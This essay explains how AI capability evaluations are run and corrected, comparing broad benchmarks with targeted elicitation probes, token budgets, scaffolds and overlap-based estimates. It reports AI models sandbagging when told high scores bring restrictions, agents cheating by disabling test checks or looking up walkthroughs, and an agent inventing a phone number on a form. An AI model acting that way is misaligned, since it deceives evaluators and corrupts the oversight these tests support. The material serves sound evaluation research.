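# Measuring true AI capability when broad evaluations and targeted probes disagree

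## Broad and targeted capability tests, and why their results differ

A capability evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, such as writing working software, proving theorems or finding security flaws. Companies and governments use these tests to help decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards. Cheap tests that cover many tasks and expensive tests that focus on a few often give different results for the same model.

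Suppose an evaluator runs a model on 200 tasks, once each, with the same instructions and budget for each task, and a program grades the answers. The model passes 60 tasks, or 30%. A small team then draws 21 tasks at random from the 140 failures and spends two weeks on them. The team gives the model better tools and a larger budget, rewrites the prompts, reads the transcripts to see where it got stuck, and lets it try again. The model passes 9 of the 21. The model itself hasn't changed, so the 30% doesn't fully measure what it can do.

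The 200-task run is a broad evaluation, which tests a model on many tasks under one fixed, fairly low-effort procedure, usually with automatic grading. Because the procedure stays the same, an evaluator can use it to compare models, track progress between releases, and cover a whole field. The team's work is a targeted probe, a high-effort attempt to get a model's best performance on a small number of tasks. A probe is better for finding out whether a model can do a task at all, but it is slow, depends on the team's skill, and in this case covers only 21 tasks. Those 21 tasks, now tested both ways, form the probed subset.

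Elicitation is everything evaluators do to bring out a model's ability. They may use prompts, tools, more computation, repeated attempts, and sometimes further training on examples (fine-tuning). The scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. Test-time compute is the computation a model may use while working on a task, which evaluators usually count in tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score under one procedure and its score under stronger elicitation.

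Some organisations list broad and targeted results separately. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave every model a budget of $300 per problem to attempt 68 open mathematical conjectures. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, solved two of them (3%). Epoch AI (2026), the research organisation that runs the benchmark, also lists solutions from its own less systematic attempts, which used larger budgets or different agent set-ups, but keeps them separate from the official runs on its results page. That seems right, because a proof found outside the protocol is still valid but can't be used to rank models. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* is a purer example of a targeted result. It announces that an AI solved a single problem, a previously unsolved conjecture from 2019, and congratulates two people by name.

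### What it means to say that a model can do a task

Here, true capability means the share of a defined set of tasks that a model can do at a stated level of effort and reliability. Without the task set, the effort and the reliability, the number has no fixed meaning. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report on AI, makes this point about effort, calling a capability claim that omits the elicitation "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

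Eliciting a model's full capability takes more than spending money. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a September 2026 post from ARC Prize, the foundation that maintains the games, gives two results for the model at its highest reasoning setting. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold, which lets it carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, and 98.6% with a scaffold that preserves its own reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The elicitation gap is 36 points, and the higher score cost less, about $17,000 against $26,000.

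People in the field have argued over which of the two results is the model's capability. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, an earlier OpenAI model scored 7.8% in the official environment and 38.3% in OpenAI's own set-up. OpenAI ran the second test itself, so the figures may not be fully comparable. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded that it is fair to use general-purpose settings available to every customer, but not a scaffold built for the benchmark. Chollet's rule is reasonable, but it is a choice about which level of effort to measure. Someone worried about a determined attacker would choose differently, since the attacker can build whatever scaffold works.

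A test that counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds can hide large differences in reliability. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and a model that succeeds on 80% is almost certain to have one. Both will quite likely be recorded as having solved the task, though the first is nearly useless to anyone who needs an answer quickly and cannot check it.

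The same confusion can arise with an ordinary score. Suppose model A always solves the same 30 of 100 tasks and never the other 70, while model B solves each task with probability 0.3. With one attempt per task, both score about 30%. If each model gets ten attempts per task and any success counts, A stays at 30% while B rises to 97%. If a task counts as solved only when all five of five attempts succeed, A still scores 30% while B falls to about 0.2%.

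Real models also differ in this way, though less starkly. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested more than twenty models on six benchmarks, with each question written in at least five equivalent wordings. If a model answers a question correctly under a share A of its wordings, the chance that at least one of k random wordings succeeds is 1 − (1 − A)^k, and the chance that all k succeed is A^k. For k = 2 the two add up to 2A, so when two models have the same average score, a lead on one measure means an equal deficit on the other. Among 118 pairs of models with average scores within two points of each other, the two measures at k = 5 ranked the models in opposite orders in 53% of cases. Most of those reversals were small, and both gaps exceeded two points in only 11 pairs. In the largest reversal, on the general-knowledge test MMLU, LLaMA-3 8B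 scored 10.0 points above LLaMA-3.1 8B when all five wordings had to succeed and 9.3 points below it when one was enough. These are short questions, so the 53% figure can't be assumed to hold for agents that work for hours on one task.

Average performance tells a user what to expect from an ordinary request. Best-case performance matters to someone who can try many times and recognise a right answer, as is possible in much software work and much crime. Worst-case performance matters where even one failure is unacceptable. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, treat a capability as a summary of the model's responses over a whole family of tasks, and show that what testing can establish depends heavily on the summary chosen. An evaluator can estimate the average over a fixed distribution from a random sample, regardless of how the model works internally.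 But they prove that black-box testing cannot in general certify worst-case claims, such as "adds every pair of numbers correctly", because the model's errors may all lie among the untested cases.

### Detectability and false successes

Detectability is the probability that a test records a success on a task that the model can do at the stated effort. The term comes from wildlife surveys. A surveyor who walks a line through a forest and counts 30 deer will have missed some that were too far away or behind trees. If the surveyor spots each deer with probability one half, a better estimate of the total is 60. One common survey method assumes that the surveyor misses nothing on the line itself, and uses this to estimate how quickly sightings fall off with distance. A targeted probe is like the line because it covers a small area where the evaluator hopes to miss nothing.

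AI papers seldom use the term "detectability". They usually refer to elicitation gaps or to a test's sensitivity, a term from medical testing that means the same thing as detectability. The elicitation gap is the percentage of tasks a model can do minus the percentage it scores, while detectability is the score divided by the percentage it can do. A model that can do 60% of the tasks but scores 30% has an elicitation gap of 30 percentage points and a detectability of 50%.

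In an older test on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro attempted 48 very hard mathematics problems twice, once in its web app and once on Epoch's own scaffold. It solved six problems in each run, but only four were the same, so it solved eight in total. Each run solved four of the six problems that the other had solved, which suggests a detectability of roughly two thirds. The numbers are tiny and the set-ups differed, but each run missed two problems that the other solved, even though their scores were identical.

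The opposite error is a false success, in which the model passes a test without demonstrating the capability. It may have found the answer online or tricked the grading program.

With these two quantities one can write down what a broad evaluation records. Split the task set by what the model can do at the stated effort and reliability. It can do a share *c* of the tasks, its true capability, and cannot do the remaining 1 − *c*. On the tasks it can do, the test records a success with probability *d*, the detectability. On the others it records one with probability *f*, the false-success rate. Adding up the two groups gives

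recorded pass rate = (*c* × *d*) + ((1 − *c*) × *f*)

Suppose that the model from the opening example can do 60% of the tasks, that detectability is 50%, and that there are no false successes. The recorded success rate is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.30. The model can do 120 of the 200 tasks, but the test records only 60 of those as successes, so the other 60 are among the 140 recorded failures. A team that draws 21 of those failures at random should expect to find 9 that the model can do, which is the number the team found.

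But many other combinations also give 30%. The last column of the table assumes a perfect probe, with which the model passes every task it can do and no others.

| Capability | Detectability | False-success rate | Recorded pass rate | Expected probe successes on 21 failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 0% | 30% | 9 |
| 30% | 100% | 0% | 30% | 0 |
| 90% | 33% | 0% | 30% | 18 |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 30% | 9 |
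| 20% | 90% | 15% | 30% | fewer than 1 |

An evaluator cannot distinguish these cases from the broad score alone, because one number cannot determine three unknowns. If the evaluator can rule out false successes, the 30% score is a lower bound, and capability lies between 30% and 100%. Otherwise it is not even a lower bound, because a model that can do none of the tasks will score 30% when the false-success rate is 30%.

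The probe considerably narrows the range of possible capabilities, but the two rows with 9 expected successes have the same broad score and probe results even though their capabilities differ by ten points. In the row with 50% capability, 20 of the 60 recorded passes are false. A team that works only on failed tasks will miss them, so someone has to check the passes as well.

Detectability in the equation is an average over tasks that can be very different. If half of the tasks within the model's reach are short, with a detectability of 90%, and half are long, with 10%, the overall figure is 50%, and a probe confined to short tasks would give a badly misleading estimate of it. A covariate is a recorded property of a task, model or test that may change detectability, such as task length or token budget.

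All three quantities also depend on the standard of effort or reliability. Model B, for example, has a 30% chance of passing each task. If "can do" means having at least an 80% chance of success on a single attempt, B's capability is zero and all its passes are false successes, although it never cheated. If "can do" means having at least an 80% chance of success within ten attempts, B can do every task, and the single-run test has a detectability of 30%. Both descriptions are correct, and the recorded score is 30% under both. It therefore makes little sense to argue over whether a broad evaluation "understates" a model before the standard is fixed.

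### Ordinary causes of disagreement, and one that is not ordinary

Detectability mostly falls for mundane reasons. The budget may run out before the model finishes. When McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) went past the usual budgets in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, scores rose by 11.7 points on one mathematics benchmark and by 0.3 on a medical one. The model may lack a tool, or a scaffold may discard its reasoning after every move, as happened on ARC-AGI-3. The model may also refuse a task it could have done, because its developer trained it to turn down requests about hacking, for example, and the grader then records a failure. Or the task may be broken, with a missing file or a grader that rejects correct answers. Tasks that nobody could pass put a ceiling on the score, a problem that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) raises along with the dependence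 of scores on prompt, scaffold and compute. Such tasks belong outside the set, because failing them gives no information about the model.

Other faults raise the score. A grader may accept wrong answers. The questions and their solutions may have leaked into the training data, in which case a pass shows little more than memorization. Agents sometimes cheat, for instance by editing the tests that check their work. Targeted probes are also vulnerable to these errors, perhaps more so, because a model with more attempts and tools has more chances to pass for the wrong reasons. Luck can also raise scores. *The Capability Frontier* (2026), whose authors include staff of the AI company Martian, notes that a single run of a single model understates what is achievable, while the best of many noisy runs overstates it.

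Sometimes the results differ because the tests cover different tasks, and neither test is at fault. The team in the example drew its 21 failures at random, but real teams tend to pick tasks where the model came close or tasks that matter most for safety, and success on those may not carry over to the rest. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap in the example. Even if we treat the 200 tasks as a random sample from a larger set, the 95% margin on a score of 30% is about six percentage points either way, too small to reach 60%.

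The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the broadest official review of the subject, drew on more than 100 experts and covers many of these problems. It describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave in the real world. This is a wider notion than the elicitation gap, which compares two tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues write that many benchmarks do not measure the ability they claim to, since multiple-choice questions let a model reach the right answer by shortcuts. They add that most developers neither track nor disclose whether test questions leaked into training. Scores also predict behaviour in use poorly. In one study they cite, models that researchers had tuned to sound warm made errors 10 to 30 percentage points more often than their counterparts while scoring about the same on benchmarks. They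 also consider it difficult to prove with high confidence that a system lacks a dangerous capability, because performance depends so much on the exact examples and prompts.

Bengio and colleagues are almost as wary of targeted tests. In red-teaming, people attack a system to find its weaknesses, and they can adapt their attacks to the model they are testing. But the results vary with who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds they get and which tools the model may use. Bengio and colleagues warn that a team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low. In the equation's terms, a probe has its own detectability, which can be well below 100%.

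The hardest cause of disagreement to deal with is sandbagging, in which a model hides its true capability by performing below it in a test. Sandbagging is easier for a model that can tell it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models are starting to show this ability reliably. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. Other researchers use model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a behaviour, so that they can try out methods on cases where they already know the truth.

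A short budget or a missing tool limits a model whether or not it is being observed, and a team with more money can fix either. A sandbagging model, however, may hold back in the probe as well. If the model with 60% capability passed 60 of the 200 tasks and then failed all 21 that the team probed, its results would match those in the table for an honest model with 30% capability and a test that misses nothing. The two tests would agree on a capability of 30%, half the true figure.

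## Building a targeted probe strong enough to serve as the reference

A targeted probe can correct a broad score only if it misses very little of what the model can do. The 60% capability in the opening example assumes that, of the 21 failed tasks the team probed, the model could do only the 9 it passed. If the probe's detectability was 75%, the model could do 12 of the 21 tasks, which scales up to 80 of the 140 failures and a capability of 70%. Most of the work of building a probe is therefore removing causes of failure that have little to do with the model's ability, and checking that few remain.

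### Six steps, from broken runs to fine-tuning

Starting with the cheap repairs makes sense because a longer run wastes money if the grader rejects correct answers. The last column of the table divides the example's nine passes among the steps, purely as an illustration.

| Step | Failures it removes | Main cost | Passes gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix broken runs | Crashes, missing files, graders that reject correct answers | Staff time to read transcripts | 1 |
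| Remove refusals | Refusals and false claims of inability | A version of the model without safeguards, or work on prompts | 1 |
| Give suitable tools and a better scaffold | Lost notes, or no way to run code | Engineering time | 3 |
| Raise the token budget | Runs that stop while the model is still making progress | A larger computing bill | 2 |
| Allow repeated attempts | Bad luck and poor first plans | The bill for one attempt, multiplied | 2 |
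| Fine-tune | Bad habits that prompts do not cure | Training data and permission to retrain the model | Not tried |

Evaluators still have to decide which failures to repair. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models, suggests sorting failures by how hard they are to fix. A spurious failure is unrelated to underlying ability, and one fix works on nearly every task. For instance, the agent's code may cut off part of the instructions, or the model may submit an answer without checking it despite having plenty of budget left. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a technical concept. Some failures fall in between. For example, a model that checks every step may run out of tokens, and telling it to check less could help on that task but hurt on others. As a rule of thumb, a failure is spurious if an attentive person without special knowledge of the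 subject could spot and correct it, and if the model keeps erring in the same direction.

Under METR's rules, evaluators fix spurious failures wherever they occur, including in the final test. They may repair the problem and rerun the task, or count the task as a pass. Rerunning seems safer, because a model that refused a task hasn't shown that it could complete it. Evaluators may also try to fix real failures on practice tasks, but they have to accept any that remain in the final test. METR called these rules informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation with them. Still, the rules guard against blaming a model for a broken grader and against helping it with each hard task until it passes.

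Experienced evaluators have broken runs too. During the tests for METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), the scoring code rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. The researcher found the error by reading transcripts from tasks where one set-up did much worse than another.

Besides objecting to dangerous requests, a model may refuse by wrongly claiming that it can't use the internet, or by doing half a task and suggesting that someone else finish it. METR expects a small amount of fine-tuning to remove most ethical refusals. An evaluator who can't retrain the model may ask the developer for a version with its safeguards switched off. For tools, METR's minimum is room to reason before acting, a command line whose output the model can see, and a way to manage tasks too long for its context window (the amount of text it can take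 in at once).

METR starts with some fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions and use tools. Commercial models already have that training, and outside evaluators often can't retrain them, so these evaluators tend to fine-tune last, if at all. Fine-tuning matters most when someone might steal the model or download an open one, because that person could fine-tune it too. Evaluators can also use it against sandbagging. Heavy training may teach a new skill instead of revealing an old one, so the team should report how much it did and must never train on solutions to the test tasks.

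### Keeping practice tasks away from the final test

Each of these steps involves trial and error, and a team that tries enough prompts on the same few tasks will eventually find one that happens to work on them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's body for testing advanced AI, summarises a checklist for limiting this in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Its researchers first establish a baseline (the model's score before the changes they want to test) and choose the type of analysis. They run a small pilot before the main experiment and keep information about the test tasks from leaking into development. They also report what didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat it.

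Without the baseline, nobody can tell how much the elicitation contributed. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold would have.

*Best Practice* (2026) is a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU. It suggests separating the tasks into two to five for exploring by hand, 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for a final test that nobody looks at until tuning is over. The absolute sizes matter more than the percentages, and a large task set doesn't need most of its tasks for tuning. Results on the exploratory tasks should be broadly in line with published scores, so they also help reveal whether a provider is serving a degraded copy of the model. The guide mainly covers automatically graded questions and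 leaves the problems of agents to other documents, but this advice is easy to apply to agents too.

The team in the opening example broke this rule by developing its prompts and tools on the same 21 tasks it used for its reported results. It could have drawn the 21 at random, set them aside, and practised on some of the other 119 failures. If a team scores much higher on its practice tasks than on the final ones, METR treats the gap as a warning that the team has tailored its methods too closely to the practice tasks. With only 21 final tasks, though, a gap of less than about 20 percentage points could easily be chance.

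METR also recommends running the whole procedure on a model whose ability is known. One option is a "password-locked" model, which is trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. If a probe can't recover abilities that a model is known to have, its failure to find them in other models is weak evidence that they are absent.

### What a larger budget buys

McFadyen and colleagues at AISI measured how much scores rise when models get far more tokens than usual. Their main experiment used three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. The models attempted five benchmarks: TerminalBench (command-line work), SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real software), FrontierMath, the hard part of HealthBench (medical conversations) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions).

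The researchers also reused AISI's earlier data from two cybersecurity tests. In the first, ten models attempted 71 "capture the flag" tasks, which require breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Each run could use up to 50 million tokens. In the second, five models attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

In the main experiment, every model worked in the same simple scaffold, a loop in which it acted, saw the result and acted again. When a run's history passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the run ended early if a second model judged three answers in a row to be equivalent.

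Each model attempted each task five times with feedback and five times without. Without feedback, the model learned only that its answer had been saved. With feedback, it learned whether the answer was correct (or its partial score on HealthBench), and the run ended once an answer was fully correct. Either way, a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, and a HealthBench run's score was its best partial score.

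The table shows the average gain, in percentage points, from using the larger budget instead of the one published tests usually allow. Where published budgets vary, it uses the highest. The last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget, averaged over both conditions.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual tokens | Tested tokens | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Gain per tenfold increase |
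|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.4 | 11.9 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 8.3 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 1.2 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores barely rose, but the budget grew by only 37%. Per tenfold increase in budget, they rose nearly as fast as FrontierMath scores. HealthBench scores barely changed even though the budget grew more than 600-fold. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it rests on twelve public problems that newer models may have seen in training, and the gains varied widely from model to model.

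Newer models gained more from large token budgets, mostly because they solved harder tasks more consistently, though they did not always need fewer tokens. A small fixed budget may therefore understate the newest models' capability the most, which makes it a poor basis for comparing generations. The Decoder's *UK AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that such a budget can even change how fast progress appears to be.

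A single run costs little. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with the security company Irregular, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of the 21 tasks in the opening example would cost about $1,050, quite possibly less than the staff time needed to read the transcripts. About 8% of AISI's tasks in that study were solved only when the limit was raised from 10 to 50 million tokens.

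Irregular proposes choosing a budget by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This figure is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish anything. It falls as the model starts to succeed, then rises as more of the money goes to runs that won't succeed. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for someone who wants value for money. A probe meant to find out whether a model can do a task at all should use a larger budget, since the model may need one to solve the hardest tasks.

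### Telling the model whether it is right

Feedback changes what the test measures. If a question has 20 plausible answers, a model with no knowledge of the subject can find the correct one within 20 tries, provided it can keep submitting answers and is told whether each one is right. The test then records a success, though the model has only shown that it can work through a list. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam for this reason.

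Even so, feedback had its largest effect on that benchmark. Between the first submission and the last, scores rose by 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. Feedback had no statistically significant effect on eventual success in the other three benchmarks. Some of the extra successes on Humanity's Last Exam may be lucky guesses. Others probably come from models that would have stopped at a wrong answer but kept reasoning after being told it was wrong.

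Whether successes that rely on feedback should count depends on how the model will be used. Someone writing software can run the tests, and a hacker knows when a break-in has worked, so feedback makes the probe more realistic in these cases. It doesn't for medical advice, because the patient has no such way to check the answer.

The condition without feedback is also more lenient than ordinary use, because a run succeeded if any of its answers was correct, even if the model could not identify which one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer in a run, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, so a user who can't tell the difference would receive the worse answer.

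Feedback can raise detectability in the earlier equation when it stops a model from giving up too soon. But it also changes the meaning of "can do", because finding the answer with a checker is an easier standard than knowing the answer. A probe with feedback can therefore produce a higher score than a broad evaluation without feedback, even if the broad evaluation detected everything the model can do without feedback.

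### When a curve flattens

Plotting the score against the tokens used shows whether the evaluator stopped too early. If the curve is still rising at the cut-off, the final score is a lower bound on what the model could do with more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues turned this into a numerical test by comparing the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

slope at the cut-off = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀(2)

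The slope is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and a curve was called flat if its slope was below 1. Since log₁₀(2) is about 0.3, a curve is flat if the last doubling of tokens added less than 0.3 points. On a pass-or-fail benchmark with 100 tasks and five runs of each, each new success during that doubling adds 0.2 points. Two more successes in 500 runs are therefore enough to change the label from flat to rising, so the label is weak evidence by itself.

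By this test, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million. On FrontierMath, the curves for the two oldest models flattened early, while those for the later models mostly kept rising. Without feedback, five of the six curves for Humanity's Last Exam flattened between the usual budget and the tested one. With feedback, Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 were still improving at the limit. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern, and on HealthBench every model's curve had flattened by 16,000 tokens.

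A flat curve is harder to interpret than a rising one. On The Last Ones, the curves for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview flattened. Sonnet 4.5 had apparently reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the attack.

The procedure can also flatten a curve. On every main benchmark except TerminalBench, over 90% of the runs without feedback ended because the model kept repeating itself, long before it ran out of tokens. Raising the token limit could not have helped those runs, but a different prompt or a fresh start might have.

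McFadyen and colleagues tested fresh starts by splitting the budget of one long run across ten separate runs and counting a task as solved if any of them succeeded. On HealthBench, where they set the pass mark at the median score, the success rate rose from 50% to 78%, although longer runs had barely improved it. On Humanity's Last Exam, it rose from 42% to 61%. Some of the newer models, however, did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one. Evaluators should try both longer runs and repeated short ones before they conclude that more computation doesn't help.

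Even if the curve flattens under both arrangements, this only shows that the scaffold, with these prompts and tools, has stopped producing successes, and does not establish an upper bound on the model's capability.

### Summarising the curve

Since performance depends on spending, an evaluator has to decide which point on the curve to report. A July 2026 note from METR sets out the options. Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of tasks at $1 per task, 40% at $10 and 50% at $100. Human experts solve 5% at $10, 40% at $80 and 50% at $100, and overtake the model beyond that. These invented figures give the following results:

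| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Score at a fixed spend of $10 | 40% |
| Score where the curve flattens | None, as it is still rising |
| Spend needed for a score of 50% | $100 |
| Returns to spending | 10 points per tenfold increase |
| Human spending that matches the model's score at $10 | $80 |
| Human cost divided by model cost, at a score of 40% | 8 |
| Highest equal spend at which the model matches or beats the humans | $100 |

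METR's "time horizon" also compares models with people. It is how long humans typically take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

The note mostly doesn't recommend one measure over another. The score at a fixed spend is the natural choice for correcting a broad score, because true capability already refers to a stated level of effort. But an evaluator should also report the returns to spending whenever the score is still rising with spend. A reader who sees only "40% at $10" can't tell that another $90 per task would raise the score to 50%.

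Estimating performance at several budgets from a single long run may give different results from running the model separately at each budget. A person with a week to finish a job works differently from someone with a day, and a model that knows its budget may also plan around it. METR suggests telling both humans and models their budget and how their work will be scored.

### How much the scaffold matters

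Evaluators often hear that their scaffolds are too basic and that commercial ones would do much better. METR tested this in February 2026 with Claude Code and Codex, the coding scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models. It compared Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop like the one McFadyen and colleagues used. It also compared GPT-5's time horizon in Codex and in Triframe, METR's more elaborate scaffold. In Triframe, copies of the model propose several actions, other copies rate them, and the scaffold carries out only the highest-rated one.

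Neither commercial scaffold clearly beat the one it was compared with. METR bootstrapped the comparison, recalculating it on many random resamples of its results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. METR also checked whether Claude Code needed more tokens by raising its budget from 8 million to 32 million, but the preliminary result barely changed.

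The transcripts suggest why Codex and Claude Code didn't help. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its work by offering further help to a user who didn't exist. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code completed a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor, and submitted it anyway. People normally use these scaffolds interactively and can correct such mistakes, whereas METR's agents worked alone. The comparison covers only two models, and METR did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that may suit the Codex scaffold better.

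The ARC-AGI-3 results from September 2026 look very different. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and at best 99.9% with the one that preserves its reasoning, slightly above the 98.6% from its highest reasoning setting. This is probably because the games require a player to work out the rules and remember them, while METR's scaffolds already gave the model what its tasks required, which left less to improve. If that is right, an evaluator should check what the model lacks before turning to a more sophisticated scaffold. Since nobody can be sure in advance, it is also worth trying at least two quite different scaffolds on the practice tasks and keeping the better one for each model. In METR's preliminary results, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe.

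### A probe with only one task

In the extreme case, evaluators put all their effort into a single task. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) describe a growing number of tests in which an agent works on a long, messy, realistic task, people help it past incidental obstacles, and experts study the record of what it did. They began their own project, CRUX, by asking Claude Opus 4.6, in a scaffold called OpenClaw, to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in the paperwork, such as certificates, a privacy policy and Apple's review forms.

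The set-up took about eight hours and $50, and two dry runs before the main test stopped short of submission. The agent then built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it for review in about 45 minutes, for $25. Apple approved it ten days later. The whole test cost about $1,000, nearly all of it because the agent kept checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent found a cheaper way of checking without being prompted, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3.

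People had to step in five times. Four of these were due to Apple's rules or a crash in the scaffold. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it had lost track of login details it already had. A broad evaluation would probably have recorded a failure at the first obstacle. But human help also makes the result harder to interpret, so Kapoor and colleagues recommend recording every intervention and the reason for it. They admit that blaming the crash on the infrastructure was a judgment call.

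The test shows that an agent could publish an app with this amount of help. It gives little evidence of how often the agent would succeed, since an agent with only a 5% chance of success could also have passed a single run. One run is also not enough to rank models, because chance may affect the result more than the difference between them. Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections, so the run gave no evidence of how the agent would deal with a rejection. The app has a sound switch that does nothing. The agent also made up a phone number for one of Apple's forms, and nobody would have learned this from the result alone.

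### Estimating what two teams both missed

Even with all these precautions, evaluators don't know how much the probe missed. METR asks them to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and ideally to let another team try. If both teams work independently on the same tasks, evaluators can use the overlap between their successes to estimate roughly how much both teams missed.

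Suppose team A gets the model to solve 40 tasks and team B gets it to solve 36, with 30 tasks on both lists. These numbers are an illustration, not the result of a study. Between them the teams have seen 40 + 36 − 30 = 46 solvable tasks. Team B solved 30 of A's 40, so its detectability on those tasks is 75%. If it is also 75% on all the other tasks the model can do, B's 36 successes are three quarters of the total, and the total is 36 / 0.75 = 48. The general formula is

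estimated total = (A's successes × B's successes) / successes in common = 40 × 36 / 30 = 48

The two teams together probably missed about two tasks. Biologists use the same method to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and count how many fish in a second catch are already marked. Two GPT-5 Pro runs on FrontierMath Tier 4 each solved six problems, four of them in common, so the method would give an estimate of 6 × 6 / 4 = 9 solvable problems, compared with the eight that at least one run solved.

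The formula assumes that B is as likely to solve a task A missed as one A solved. This is its weak point, because both teams usually find the same tasks easy and the same tasks hard. If the model can do 80 tasks, 40 easy and 40 hard, each team might have a 90% chance of getting it to solve each easy task but only a 10% chance with each hard one. Each team will then record an average of 36 + 4 = 40 successes, with about 33 in common (40 × 0.9² + 40 × 0.1² = 32.8). The formula gives 40 × 40 / 32.8, or about 49, which is far below the true 80 even though the teams never communicated. Because 49 is close to the 47 tasks that at least one team solved, the estimate also wrongly suggests that the teams missed very little.

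If neither team can solve any of the hard tasks, perhaps because both lack the same tool, an estimate based on the overlap between their successes will miss those tasks. It will also miss tasks on which the model deliberately fails for everyone. The estimate can also be too high. If A specialises in web attacks and B in cryptography, they will have few successes in common even when each has found nearly everything in its own field, and the formula will overestimate the total. False successes that only one team records also inflate the estimate.

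The first problem is probably the larger one in most probes, so it is safer to treat the 48 as a low estimate. Grouping the tasks by difficulty and applying the formula to each group removes part of the error, provided each group is large enough. In the example with 80 tasks, the formula would give the correct estimate of 40 for the easy group. In the hard group, each team would have four successes, most likely with none in common, and the formula gives no estimate when there is no overlap. It also helps if the second team builds its own scaffold and writes its own prompts, since a team that borrows the first team's tools will tend to fail on the same tasks.

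## When the targeted probe overstates capability

The extra tools, attempts and feedback that keep a probe from missing abilities can also let a model pass a task without having the ability it tests. A false pass distorts the estimate more in a probe than in a broad evaluation because a probe has fewer tasks. In the opening example, each of the 21 probed tasks represents nearly seven of the 140 failures, so one false pass adds about three percentage points to the estimated capability. If two of the nine passes were false, the estimate would drop from 60% to 53%.

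### Cheating

A model cheats when it passes by a route that the rules forbid or that the evaluator did not mean to allow. For *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched old test transcripts at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US counterpart to AISI, and found models that had looked up walkthroughs of hacking challenges, disabled the checks in a coding test, or consulted newer versions of the code they had to repair. On two well-known benchmarks, Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, models passed by cheating in only about 0.3% of runs. The rate was 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, which asks models to exploit known security flaws, because models crashed the target server, which takes a different skill from exploiting the flaw. These figures are all lower bounds.

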